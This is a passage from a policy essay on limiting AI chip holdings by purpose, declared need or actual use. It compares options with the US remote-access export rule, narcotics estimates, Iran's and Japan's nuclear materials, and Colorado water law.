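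Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s. For 16 hours a day, it needs all of them to answer users' questions. For the other eight hours, it needs only 3,000 and uses the remaining 7,000 to train its next model. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those 7,000 chips perform about 8 × 10²² operations a night. In 13 nights they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty prohibits training altogether.

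### Listing the permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention can end its list of permitted purposes with the open-ended phrase "other peaceful purposes" because the purpose it forbids is narrow. Nearly everyone agrees that using a chemical to poison people is different from using it to make ink.

An open list of this kind would permit the night's training, because building a better assistant is peaceful by any ordinary meaning of the word. The company could still build the superhuman AI that Scher and colleagues fear, without meaning any harm. A purpose test is good at identifying people who mean harm, but poor at stopping people who cause it by succeeding at something they consider beneficial.

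A ban on large training runs, whatever their purpose, would cover the cluster but bring back a fixed compute threshold. A limit by purpose fits better if the worry is that a hostile government will use AI to design weapons, because then the purpose is what makes the work dangerous.

The other option is a closed list of permitted purposes. If the list contained only serving users, reading medical scans and forecasting the weather, it would outlaw night training, but also every honest use the drafters had not thought of. The drafters would also have to define "serving users" very carefully, because training can involve the same kind of work. During reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating answers to tasks, as they do when serving the public. The main difference is that the answers are then scored and the model learns from the scores.

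### What the quantity shows

The quantity of growth medium Iraq imported was good evidence because bacteria use up the medium they grow in. Medium that a hospital has used cannot also feed anthrax, so an inspector can subtract legitimate use from total imports and ask about the rest. This method does not work for chips, because answering questions does not use up a chip and the same chip can later serve another purpose.

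The company in the example needs 10,000 chips for its daytime service and holds 10,000, so it has no excess under the quantity test. Because its training at night requires no extra chips, the number it holds gives no evidence of that training.

An inspector could instead compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours the service uses. The cluster has 240,000 chip-hours a day and the service uses 184,000, which leaves 56,000 to be explained. This is closer to the case of the missing growth medium. But the inspector would need a trustworthy record of what the chips did, and the company could use the remaining hours for a permitted job, such as summarising documents overnight.

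The type of hardware may be a better sign of its purpose than the amount. A copy of a model that answers questions usually runs on a few chips, or a few dozen, while a large training run needs fast links among thousands. If a company says it only serves users but has bought a network built for training, its hardware doesn't match its stated purpose. A regulator could require serving clusters to lack such links, which would slow large training runs without much harm to the service.

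Hardware type is still not conclusive evidence of purpose, because engineers find ways to use hardware for jobs it was not built for. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that Chinese companies including ByteDance found they could train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia chips meant for desktop computers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* adds that in early tests the chips could handle pretraining only for small models, and that their limited memory holds them back.

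In that case, though, one can infer a good deal about the buyer's purpose from the type and quantity of chips together. The same article reports that Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million of these RTX Pro 5500 chips, more than the 6 million that Nvidia plans to make over the next one to two years. A single desktop chip has many innocent uses, but an AI company that orders hundreds of thousands is presumably not buying them for its employees' computers. It might still want them for serving users rather than training.

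### Checking what the chips do

Chemical inspectors can take samples, and equipment that made a nerve agent may carry traces of it long after. A chip keeps no trace of earlier work once its owner clears its memory. An inspector who visits the example cluster at noon will find 10,000 chips being used to answer questions, as the company declared, whatever they were used for overnight. The regulator would need monitoring that runs through the night, and what that monitoring can reveal depends on the technical methods available to inspectors.

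A rule can need less checking if it limits each cluster to one purpose. The company would have to keep one cluster for serving and another for training, and any training on the serving cluster, however small, would be a breach. An inspector would then need to find only one forbidden job to prove a breach, and would not have to work out how much of the cluster's time went to each purpose.

Exclusive use wastes hardware. In the example, 7,000 chips would be idle for eight hours every night, which wastes almost a quarter of the cluster's capacity. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this idle time is worth about $41 million a year. The company could avoid some of the loss by renting the chips at night to customers with permitted work, but those customers would need checking too.

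### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026 the United States adopted a rule that combines a fixed threshold with an exemption for exclusive use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting the computing power of chips they are not allowed to buy.

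An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of those countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also restricts the manufacture of advanced chips for some foreign designers.

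National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Either quantity is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import in a year without a licence. The threshold applies to the combined hardware of data centres that share work over a network, to stop operators from avoiding it by dividing a cluster among several buildings.

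The threshold is low for a company that trains leading models but high compared with the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 757 H100s would take 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. Apparently, a customer could also rent that many from each of several unconnected data centres. As the National Law Review points out, the rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in Virginia.

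Above the threshold, the bureau reviews applications case by case. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the rule lists no factors for deciding them and that officials expect about a hundred more applications a year. So purpose may well affect who gets a licence, but an applicant cannot tell from the rule how much it matters or which purposes officials will favour.

### The exemption for recommender systems

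The rule names one purpose that needs no licence. A data centre may supply any amount of computing power to a Chinese company for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the definition, which refers to "SI tools" because a presidential order replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. The tools must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to sort or screen commercial goods, services and content or recommend them to users. They must do this with data on how users behave, on past transactions or on the items themselves.

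The definition leaves out any system designed or used to generate new content, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten's summary mentions text, images, audio, video and software. The supplier must also file an online report with the bureau. Katten says the report must identify the customer, state how much computing power it gets and describe the checks the supplier carried out.

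The bureau explains the exemption only briefly, saying that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as the training and running of advanced models. This is plausible for most of the dangers that the rule lists, such as better weapons and cyber-espionage, since a system that recommends products is little help with either. But the list also includes "weaponized disinformation", and the ranking system of a large social network determines what hundreds of millions of people see. A government worried about Chinese influence on public opinion might regard that as one of the more sensitive uses of a chip.

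A more practical worry is that the exemption is granted because of the software but applies to hardware that can also run other software. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 2,000 H100s (about 32 million TPP) in Japan to rank its videos. If it does nothing else with them and the supplier files the report, nobody needs a licence. If it also trains a chatbot on them at night, the chips are no longer used exclusively for a permitted purpose, and the exemption no longer covers even the daytime work. The bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer that requires a licence, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale notes that whoever has the hardware must get this licence, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing it.

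As written, the rule handles the two-job cluster without anyone having to measure how much of each day goes to training, because any such use ends the exemption. It is less clear whether training the ranking software itself at night would end the exemption, since the definition describes what the tools do for users and does not mention how a company develops them.

The American exemption has no test of quantity. A company that claimed to need 100,000 chips for recommendations would only have to use them exclusively for that, whereas the general purpose criterion would require the number of chips to be consistent with that use. The report gives officials the total computing power, so they could notice a small retailer with a suspiciously large cluster. But the excess itself breaks no rule, so they would have to treat it as a reason to investigate, as the inspectors did in Iraq.

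Enforcement depends mostly on chip suppliers and data centres. A supplier has to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask questions, but mainly about who the customers are, which is much easier to establish than what they run on the chips.

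### Doubts about the exemption's scope

Lawyers have already found places where the exemption is hard to apply. The most urgent problem involves data centres that served Chinese recommender systems before the rule. According to Katten, the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by saying that their operators may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Katten advises anyone who plans to rely on the exemption to confirm first that it is available. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also raises the question of how the 90-day deadline and the exemption fit together.

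The line between ranking and generating may cause more trouble in the long run. Suppose a shopping app uses a language model to read product reviews but shows users only a ranked list of shoes. By WilmerHale's account, the app might qualify for the exemption if regulators look at the whole system, because it organises existing content and creates none. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says the exemption does not extend to systems "incorporating generative models", which would rule the app out. As companies build language models into more of their recommenders, the second reading would exempt fewer of them.

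It is also unclear how the exemption applies when one data centre does both kinds of work on separate chips. Holland & Knight describes it as covering computing power provided exclusively for recommenders, so 2,000 exempt chips might not count towards the threshold. The video company could then rent another 700 in the same building to train models and stay below 12 million TPP. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender, so by renting the extra 700 chips the company could lose the exemption on all 2,700.

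The whole rule may be open to legal challenge. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that in 2009 and again in 2014, the bureau took the position that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. Without such a law, WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule. A purpose test for rented chips needs this authority more than a ban on shipments does, because the use can change long after the chips have arrived.

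### Reactions and workarounds

Most public reaction has been to the restriction rather than the exemption. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the rule an abuse of export controls, and that bankers were reconsidering financing for a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. It also quotes Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access".

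ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Their importance for training explains why the government was willing to exempt recommenders, because it could do so without giving up much of what it wanted to restrict.

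Early reports suggest that the rule is affecting AI developers. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, the start-up Moonshot AI warned that its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips to Chinese suppliers. The companies had not settled the amounts because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

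Some companies could use the exemption to free up chips for training without breaking its terms. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs enormous recommender systems and also trains language models. Suppose such a company has 50,000 chips in China that rank videos. It could rent chips abroad to take over the ranking, report that use honestly through its supplier, and use the 50,000 at home for training. Every rented chip would serve the permitted purpose, but the company would have more computing power for training, which the rule is meant to restrict.

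This has practical limits. Ranking videos from another country adds delay, China restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, and the chips at home may be slower or badly connected. But the problem would arise under any rule that judges chips by purpose one cluster at a time. To prevent it, a regulator would have to judge the combined purpose of everything the company holds and rents, in every country.

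## Needs declared in advance and reviewed by others

A regulator can set up a procedure that settles need case by case instead of defining it in general. Each holder declares how much it will need over the next year, an outside body reviews the declaration, and the resulting number is the holder's limit until the next review. Governments have used this procedure for medical narcotics since the 1930s. Two nuclear cases follow it less closely. Iran and six world powers argued for nearly two years over how much uranium enrichment Iran needed, and Japan has long promised to hold no plutonium without a use for it.

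### How the narcotics estimates work

The current rules, in the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975), commit governments to limit drugs such as morphine to medical and scientific purposes. Yearly estimates turn this restriction on use into quantities. A 1931 treaty already required such estimates, according to the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, a short history of the 1961 treaty.

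Every year, each government sends the International Narcotics Control Board four figures for each drug:

- how much patients and researchers will consume
- how much factories will turn into other drugs
- how much the country wants in stock on 31 December
- how much the government will add to its "special stocks", which it keeps for its own purposes and for emergencies

It must also tell the Board how it worked the figures out.

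The International Narcotics Control Board has thirteen members, who serve for five years and may not hold a job that could compromise their impartiality. The Board can ask a government to explain an estimate, then confirm it or amend it with the government's consent. If they disagree, the Board may publish its own estimate. It also makes an estimate for any country that sends none, so a government cannot escape a limit by not submitting one. Confirmed estimates have legal force, and other countries can use their total to see the most that a state may acquire through imports and manufacture, according to the Board's *Narcotic Drugs* (2024).

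Suppose a country expects patients to consume 500 kilograms of morphine next year and factories to turn another 200 kilograms into other drugs. It has 100 kilograms in stock and wants 150 by the end of the year. Its total estimate is 500 + 200 + 50, or 750 kilograms, and it imports all 750. If patients consume only 400 kilograms, the country finishes the year with 250 in stock, which is 100 more than it declared. The Board then deducts 100 kilograms from what the country may make or import the following year.

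Because of this deduction, a government gains little by exaggerating how much its patients will consume. It could still declare that it wants a very large stock. The treaty sets no maximum for that figure, so the Board has to notice and ask why.

Governments later report their consumption and stocks each year and their imports and exports each quarter, and the Board checks the estimates against these reports. If exporters have sent a country more of a drug than its estimated total, the Board can notify their governments, which must then stop authorising exports of that drug to the country for the rest of the year. They may make an exception if the drug is essential for treating the sick. The Board has no police, so the exporting countries do most of the enforcing.

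Forecasts go wrong, so a government may send a supplementary estimate at any time during the year, explaining what has changed. Governments use this option. The International Narcotics Control Board's *Estimated World Requirements of Narcotic Drugs* (1973) is the fourth supplement to the estimates for 1972, issued on the last day of that year.

The system tracks drugs only until a wholesaler supplies them to a pharmacist, hospital or laboratory, at which point they count as consumed. If a hospital imports morphine directly, the whole shipment counts as consumed in the year it enters the country, according to *Annex A*, a set of the Board's definitions published by the British government. A hospital could therefore hold five years' supply without adding to the country's declared stock.

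### Untreated pain and oversupply

In 2009, Human Rights Watch reported that Burkina Faso had estimated it would need 49 grams of morphine that year. A patient dying in severe pain from cancer or AIDS typically needs 60 to 75 milligrams a day for about three months, or roughly six grams, so the estimate was enough for about eight people in a country of some 15 million.

Burkina Faso was an extreme case of a common problem. In 2017 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* found that low-income countries received 0.1 of the about 298 tonnes of opioid painkillers, measured as morphine, distributed worldwide each year. Most of this shortage had causes other than the estimates: many doctors in these countries had no training in using morphine, and many officials feared addiction. But a government that bases its estimate on last year's consumption will declare a tiny need if hardly anyone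 received treatment that year. The treaty requires the Board to ensure an adequate supply of drugs as well as to limit it, but the Board cannot make a government ask for more.

The opposite failure happened in the United States, where drug companies shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, according to federal data obtained by the Washington Post. Many of the pills fed an epidemic of addiction. American officials had meanwhile more than quadrupled the amount of oxycodone that manufacturers could make in a year. Doctors had prescribed most of the pills, so on paper they met a medical need, and rising sales looked like rising need. A reviewer who compared the country's estimates with its consumption would have found a fairly close match.

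Both failures come from measuring need by past use. The procedure can detect a country that acquires far more than it declared, but it is poor at detecting one whose declaration misstates its need in the same way its past use does.

### Iran's practical needs

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb. In November 2013 Iran and six powers, including the United States, agreed on the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), an interim deal that also outlined a final one. According to the text EA WorldView published, the final deal would let Iran enrich uranium within "mutually agreed parameters consistent with practical needs".

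In July 2014 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that his officials put the country's enrichment need at 190,000 separative work units a year, while the other side in the nuclear talks wanted Iran to accept 10,000. A separative work unit measures enrichment effort, and one of Iran's older centrifuges performs roughly one a year. Khamenei conceded that Iran might not need the full capacity for another five years.

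Both figures were arithmetically sound, but the two sides disagreed over whether a country needs to make something it can buy. Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, takes somewhat more than 100,000 units a year to fuel, and Iran planned to build others. But Russia was supplying Bushehr's fuel, so the six powers could answer that Iran needed very little enrichment of its own. A chip regulator would have the same argument with a company that could rent computing power but insists on owning it.

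The final agreement, the *JCPOA* (2015), kept the phrase "consistent with practical needs" in its preface, but it no longer mattered much because the agreement also set numerical limits. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its older centrifuges, which gave it about half the capacity Khamenei had complained about. For fifteen years, it could hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, weighed as the gas that centrifuges use.

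American negotiators based these limits on an estimate of danger. They wanted Iran to be at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, and worked back from that to the number of centrifuges and the size of the stock. The 300-kilogram limit would make little sense as a measure of need, because a stock that size contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, around 1% of what Bushehr uses in a year.

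The rule for heavy water was much closer to a need test. Some reactors use heavy water to sustain their nuclear reaction, and these reactors can be good at producing plutonium. Iran was redesigning one at Arak. The parties estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes of heavy water until the new reactor started and 90 tonnes afterwards, including the water inside the reactor, and Iran had to offer any surplus for sale abroad. Like chips, heavy water can be used for years, because a reactor loses very little of it. The parties could still estimate how much Iran needed, because the amount depended mostly on the size of one reactor.

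These precise limits let inspectors detect even small breaches, but they did not keep the agreement from collapsing. In November 2016 inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes of heavy water, 0.1 tonnes over the limit, and Iran soon sent 11 tonnes abroad. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium in July 2019, and inspectors confirmed it the same day. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the level used in power stations, and United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025.

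### Japan's plutonium

Japan has a need test for plutonium, yet it holds about 44 tonnes. The country "upholds the principle of not possessing plutonium without specific purposes", according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office. The purpose is almost always to make mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium that some ordinary nuclear power stations can burn.

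Japan uses yearly declarations, as the narcotics treaty does. Power companies and the state's nuclear research agency publish plans for using their plutonium, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government body, publishes its opinion of them. Its opinion (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2025) repeated the principle and the 2018 policy of reducing the plutonium stock.

Japan's plutonium stock has fallen slowly. It was 46.9 tonnes at the end of 2016, and The Japan Times (2017) saw little prospect that the country's reactors would use all of it. It rose to about 47.3 tonnes, then fell to 45.7 at the end of 2018, according to The Japan Times (2019). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025) gives 44.5 tonnes for 2023 and 44.4 for 2024, and the Cabinet Office gives 44.4 for 2025. At the average pace since the end of 2017, Japan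 would take about 120 years to use up the rest.

Even that pace overstates the effect of recent policy. No Japanese reactor started using any of this plutonium in 2024 or 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) attributes a recent drop of about 0.05 tonnes in its estimate to radioactive decay.

Having a specific purpose for its plutonium has not kept Japan's stock small, because the purpose has no deadline. Japan separated much of the plutonium, or paid Britain and France to do so, when it expected to have many more reactors burning it. It shut its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and only a few of those that have restarted can use plutonium fuel. Japan still plans to use the plutonium, so every tonne still has a purpose, including 21.7 tonnes in Britain, which decided in 2011 to close its only commercial plant for turning plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel.

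The policy is good at showing the world how much plutonium Japan has, but it has been much less effective at limiting the amount. Japan publishes more detail than international guidelines specify, and in June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) again concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. According to the Cabinet Office, the amount of plutonium inside Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes during 2025 because 1.3 tonnes arrived from France as finished fuel for two reactors at Takahama.

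### What made these needs reviewable

Reviewers could test these claims because they knew roughly how fast people or machines used the material, because most of it was in a few known places, and because someone could weigh or count it. These conditions held better in some cases than in others.

| Holding | What determines the need | Where most of it is | How inspectors measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
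| Morphine | Number of patients and usual doses | Licensed factories and wholesalers, then many pharmacies | By weight, from trade and sales records |
| Iran's enrichment capacity | Fuel for its reactors, if Iran must make its own | Two plants | By counting centrifuges |
| Iran's heavy water | The size of one reactor | One production site and its stores | By weight and purity |
| Japan's plutonium | Reactors able to burn it | A small number of guarded sites in three countries | By weight, to the kilogram |

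Measuring the stock was the easiest part. At Japan's reprocessing plants, the records and physical measurements for 2025 differed by 3.2 kilograms in a stock of about 3,800 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so this accuracy is useful, but it doesn't show whether Japan needs the plutonium.

A country's needs were easier to settle when the rate of use was known. A health ministry can multiply the number of cancer patients by a normal dose, and an engineer can calculate how much water fills a reactor. In the dispute over enrichment, engineers on both sides could do the calculation, but it depended on a political choice about who should make the fuel. Because the two sides disagreed about that choice, more accurate inspection could not have narrowed the gap between 190,000 and 10,000.

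### A yearly declaration for AI chips

A chip regulator could copy most of the narcotics procedure. Each October, a company would declare the maximum number of H100-equivalents it expects to need for each kind of work the following year, how many spares it wants, and how it made the estimates. By the end of December, a reviewer would confirm or reduce the total. The confirmed number would limit the company's holdings for a year and then expire.

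Morphine estimates limit how much a country acquires in a year, because patients use the drug up. Chips last longer than a year, so a chip declaration has to cover all the chips a company holds. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips and plans to retire 1,000. It declares that it will need 25,000, made up of 14,000 to serve customers, 9,000 to train models and 2,000 spares. If the reviewer confirms the whole declaration, the company may add 6,000 chips to the 19,000 it is keeping. If the reviewer accepts only 6,000 for training, the limit is 22,000 and the company may buy 3,000.

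In June the company signs a large customer and needs 2,000 more chips. It sends a supplementary declaration with the contract attached, and the reviewer raises the limit to 24,000. At the end of the year, the company reports what it used. If serving customers never took more than 12,000 chips at once, the reviewer has reason to doubt its next forecast.

The narcotics treaty deducts any surplus from the next year's imports. That works less well for chips, because a company that has stopped growing may have no purchases to reduce. The chips it doesn't need would stay in its data centre indefinitely, as surplus plutonium has stayed in Britain. The regulator would therefore need the power to order the company to sell or rent out the surplus. Each declaration should also give a date by which the declared work will start.

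If a company declared nothing, the reviewer could limit it to the number of chips it had used the year before. Small holders would not have to declare. The Board reviews about 200 countries and territories, and a chip regulator could probably review a similar number of large companies, but not every laboratory with two servers. A fixed threshold, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents, could determine who must declare, as the FCC's screen determines which spectrum deals the agency examines more closely.

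Sellers could do much of the enforcement, as exporting countries do for morphine. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and TSMC makes them, so very few firms would need to cooperate with a rule against selling buyers more chips than their confirmed number. Chips are also easy to count, and manufacturers can give each one a serial number. Smuggled and second-hand chips would escape this check, and cloud companies would also have to apply it to rentals.

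Large data centres also meet the condition that stocks be held in a few known places, since they are hard to hide and need a lot of power. But counting the chips in them is easier than knowing what the chips do. Morphine that reaches a pharmacy has at least left the wholesaler's stock for good, whereas a company can install chips and leave them idle. A regulator that treated chips as "used" once installed would miss the idle ones, repeating the treaty's mistake with drugs stored in hospital basements.

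A reviewer can work out a hospital's or bank's rate of use by comparing its records with those of similar holders. But if a developer chooses the size of its own training runs, the reviewer could check its arithmetic and still have no basis for saying how much hardware would be enough, as with Iran's uranium enrichment.

Reviewing all declarations together would help when two developers each want 10% more chips than the other. A reviewer who saw both declarations could refuse both increases on the ground that each developer needs more chips only to stay ahead of the other. This would work only if one reviewer had authority over both developers, which is unlikely when one is American and the other Chinese.

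The reviewer would also need more power than the Board has. The Board can amend an estimate only with the consent of the country concerned, so it relies on embarrassment, and an AI company that believed it was close to overtaking its rivals might tolerate a lot of embarrassment. A national regulator could impose a lower estimate and let the company appeal. It would need engineers who understand training plans well enough to challenge them, but most of those engineers work for the companies under review.

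Publishing declared needs would also be harder for chips than for narcotics, because a company's plans for next year's chips would be very valuable to its competitors. The International Narcotics Control Board publishes every country's estimates and compares past estimates with reported figures, as in *Narcotic Drugs* (2023). Any exporter can look up a buyer's total, and any critic can ask why a country of 15 million people needs 49 grams of morphine. A chip regulator could publish only the confirmed total, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator, and rivals could still learn a lot from a limit that had doubled.

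Renewing the limit every year partly solves the problem that fixed thresholds become outdated. If software improvements let a company do the same work with a third as many chips, the reviewer can lower its limit at the next review without a treaty amendment. However, the company will probably declare new work for the freed chips. Its confirmed need may then stay the same or rise, while a limit meant to prevent dangerous training runs would have to fall.

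Governments would probably also want to copy the narcotics treaty's exemption for special stocks, which are drugs they hold for purposes such as supplying the armed forces. They report how much they add to these stocks, but the Board cannot question the amounts. This matters little for morphine, because even a large army needs a limited amount. If the same exemption applied to chips, a government could assign its largest training project to the defence ministry. The reviewer would see how many chips the ministry had bought but could not ask what they were for.

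## Limits that depend on actual use

Under a use test, a holder that leaves its chips idle for long enough loses the right to hold them. A hospital that buys 100 chips to read scans but never unpacks them would fail this test. It would still pass a purpose test, because reading scans is a permitted purpose, and it would pass a need test if reading its scans takes 100 chips. A company that runs 100 chips day and night on work that 50 could do would pass a simple use test but fail a need test.

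The western United States has applied a use test to water for more than a century.

### Beneficial use in western water law

Western rivers cannot supply everyone who wants their water, so most western states follow a rule called prior appropriation. In a shortage, whoever first put the water to use takes a full share before anyone who came later, but the holder has to keep using it. Peter Fleming, a lawyer for the Colorado River District, says in The Water Desk's *State water task force issues anti-profiteering report; critics say it falls short* that a person can leave a car in a barn for 50 years but can't do that with water.

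A 1902 federal irrigation law makes beneficial use "the basis, the measure, and the limit of the right" (US Code, *Water right as appurtenant to land and extent of right*, 2020). Use is the basis because a farmer acquires the right by irrigating, not just by buying land beside the river. It is the measure because the right is worth only what the use consumes. Suppose a Colorado farmer takes 100 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). His crops consume 60 and the other 40 drain back to the river. If he sells the right to a city, the city gets roughly 60. *How Diversion and Beneficial Use of Water Affect the Value and Measure* (Waskom, Rein and colleagues, 2016) explains why taking 150 would not have helped him: the extra water would have drained back too. Use is also the limit, since any water beyond what the crops require counts as waste and officials can cut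 it off.

Many farmers believe otherwise, and some of their lawyers tell them to take their full allowance every year even if they don't need it. Rein, in *Use your water rights or lose them*, warns that this deprives downstream neighbours of water and can harm fish. Waskom and colleagues call the advice a misapplication of the law, but they concede that the law does discourage conservation in one way, because a farmer who switches to crops that consume less water may have less water to sell later. Colorado now protects people who cut their use under certain conservation programmes from this loss.

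If the owner of a water right leaves all or part of it unused for ten years, Colorado law presumes that he has abandoned the unused part. He can rebut the presumption by showing that he never meant to give it up, for instance that he stopped using the water because a flood destroyed the gate to his ditch.

### The ban on speculation

A strict use test would make large projects impossible, because nobody can use a reservoir's water before building the reservoir. Colorado courts therefore grant conditional rights, which hold the owner's place in the queue during construction. Every six years, the owner must show reasonable progress. Speculators can exploit conditional rights by claiming a river's water early and selling their place to whoever later needs it.

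The leading case is the Colorado Supreme Court's *Colorado River Water Conservation Dist. v. Vidler Tunnel Water Co* (1979). Vidler, a private company, had spent about $122,000 on surveys and plans for a reservoir, and a trial court gave it a conditional right to store 156,238 acre-feet. Vidler meant to use about 2,000 acre-feet on land it owned or leased. The city of Golden had an option to buy another 2,000. Vidler hoped to sell most of the rest to other cities, but had held only preliminary talks with them.

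The Supreme Court refused to let Vidler reserve water that it only hoped to sell. *Colorado's Anti-Speculation Water Doctrine* (Hobbs, 2014) quotes the judges' explanation that the state constitution guarantees "a right to appropriate, not a right to speculate". They feared that rich buyers would otherwise monopolise the unclaimed water. A regional study projected that the Denver area would need a great deal of new water, so Vidler could probably have found customers, but nobody had firmly committed to using its water.

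By this reasoning, a broker who buys 50,000 chips because he expects demand to rise is a speculator, unlike a cloud company with signed customer contracts for the same number. A cloud company that rents chips by the hour to any customer is hard to classify.

The doctrine also covers people who buy an existing right and want to change its use. Hobbs (2009) describes a case in which investors tried to convert a third of a canal company's shares from farming to city use. They did not specify where anyone would use the water, so the court stopped them.

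An investor who does use the water is much harder to stop. A New York hedge fund has been buying irrigated farmland in western Colorado. Such an investor can satisfy the test by continuing to irrigate while it waits for the price to rise. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 20-048* (2020) set up a working group to strengthen the law against speculation. Sackett reports in *Colorado work group fails to reach consensus in anti-speculation report* that the group met for nearly a year without agreeing on what to do.

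### How many years a city may plan for

Colorado gives cities more latitude than other claimants. A city may claim water for future residents without any contracts, because the courts regard planning for normal growth as prudent.

In *Pagosa Area Water and Sanitation District v. Trout Unlimited* (2007), the Colorado Supreme Court considered how far ahead a water district may plan. Two districts around the town of Pagosa Springs wanted to fill a new reservoir. The main supplier had delivered about 2,900 acre-feet in 2005, in an area with 9,500 people. A trial court let the districts store 64,000 acre-feet a year, 22 times as much, to serve growth up to 2100. Trout Unlimited, a group that protects fisheries, appealed.

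The districts' own records weakened their case. In 2003 their engineer had reported that 12,000 acre-feet of storage would meet demand in 2040. He later called it "a no-brainer" to claim enough water to fill the whole site, partly because the town was considering a water-sports course that could have claimed much of the river's flow. Trout Unlimited cited a National Research Council study that advised against population forecasts more than about 30 years ahead.

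The Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that a city must prove that its planning period is reasonable, that evidence supports its population forecast for that period, and that the forecast population will reasonably need the water it claims beyond its current supply. The court said judges should look closely at any period over 50 years, the length it had accepted for a much larger project in 1996. Justice Eid objected that this was effectively a 50-year cap. Justice Coats thought the court should have focused on how long the project would reasonably take to complete.

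The districts then asked for a period ending in 2075 and offered no new evidence. The trial court moved the end date to 2055, and Trout Unlimited appealed again.

| End of period | Who proposed it | Storage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | The engineer in 2003; Trout Unlimited in the second appeal | 12,000 acre-feet | The Supreme Court allowed a longer period |
| 2055 | The trial court, after the first appeal | 25,300 acre-feet | The Supreme Court upheld the period but not the amount |
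| 2075 | The districts, after the first appeal | 29,000 acre-feet | The trial court shortened it |
| 2100 | The districts, originally | 64,000 acre-feet a year, with refilling | The Supreme Court sent it back |

In *Pagosa Area Water and Sanitation District v. Trout Unlimited* (2009), the Colorado Supreme Court accepted a planning period ending in 2055, partly because the reservoir would not be ready until about 2025. It did not accept the amount of water the districts claimed. Their engineer had not considered how people would use the land, or that 65% of the county was public or tribal land. The districts had also claimed extra water in case the US Forest Service ordered them to leave more in the river, but there was no evidence that they had asked whether it might. The court did accept that the districts might need a reserve, which the trial court had set at a full year's supply.

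The trial court had also ordered "reality checks" every six years to compare the forecasts with actual population and water use. A regulator could do the same for chips, but much more often, since a chip may be nearly worthless after six years.

In the 1996 case, the judges recognized that a city's forecast can be self-fulfilling, because a city with plenty of water can grow more easily. They held that a city must do more than promise that it would grow if it had the water. An AI developer makes a similar promise when it asks for 100,000 chips, arguing that a better model will attract customers. A regulator could ask the developer for independent evidence too.

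### Flights flown to keep a slot

A slot at a crowded airport is permission to take off or land at a set time. European airlines normally have to use a slot at least 80% of the time to keep it for the following year. For a daily slot in a season of 180 days, that means at least 144 flights. National Geographic explains that the rule encourages airlines either to fly their slots or to trade them or hand them back so that competitors can use them.

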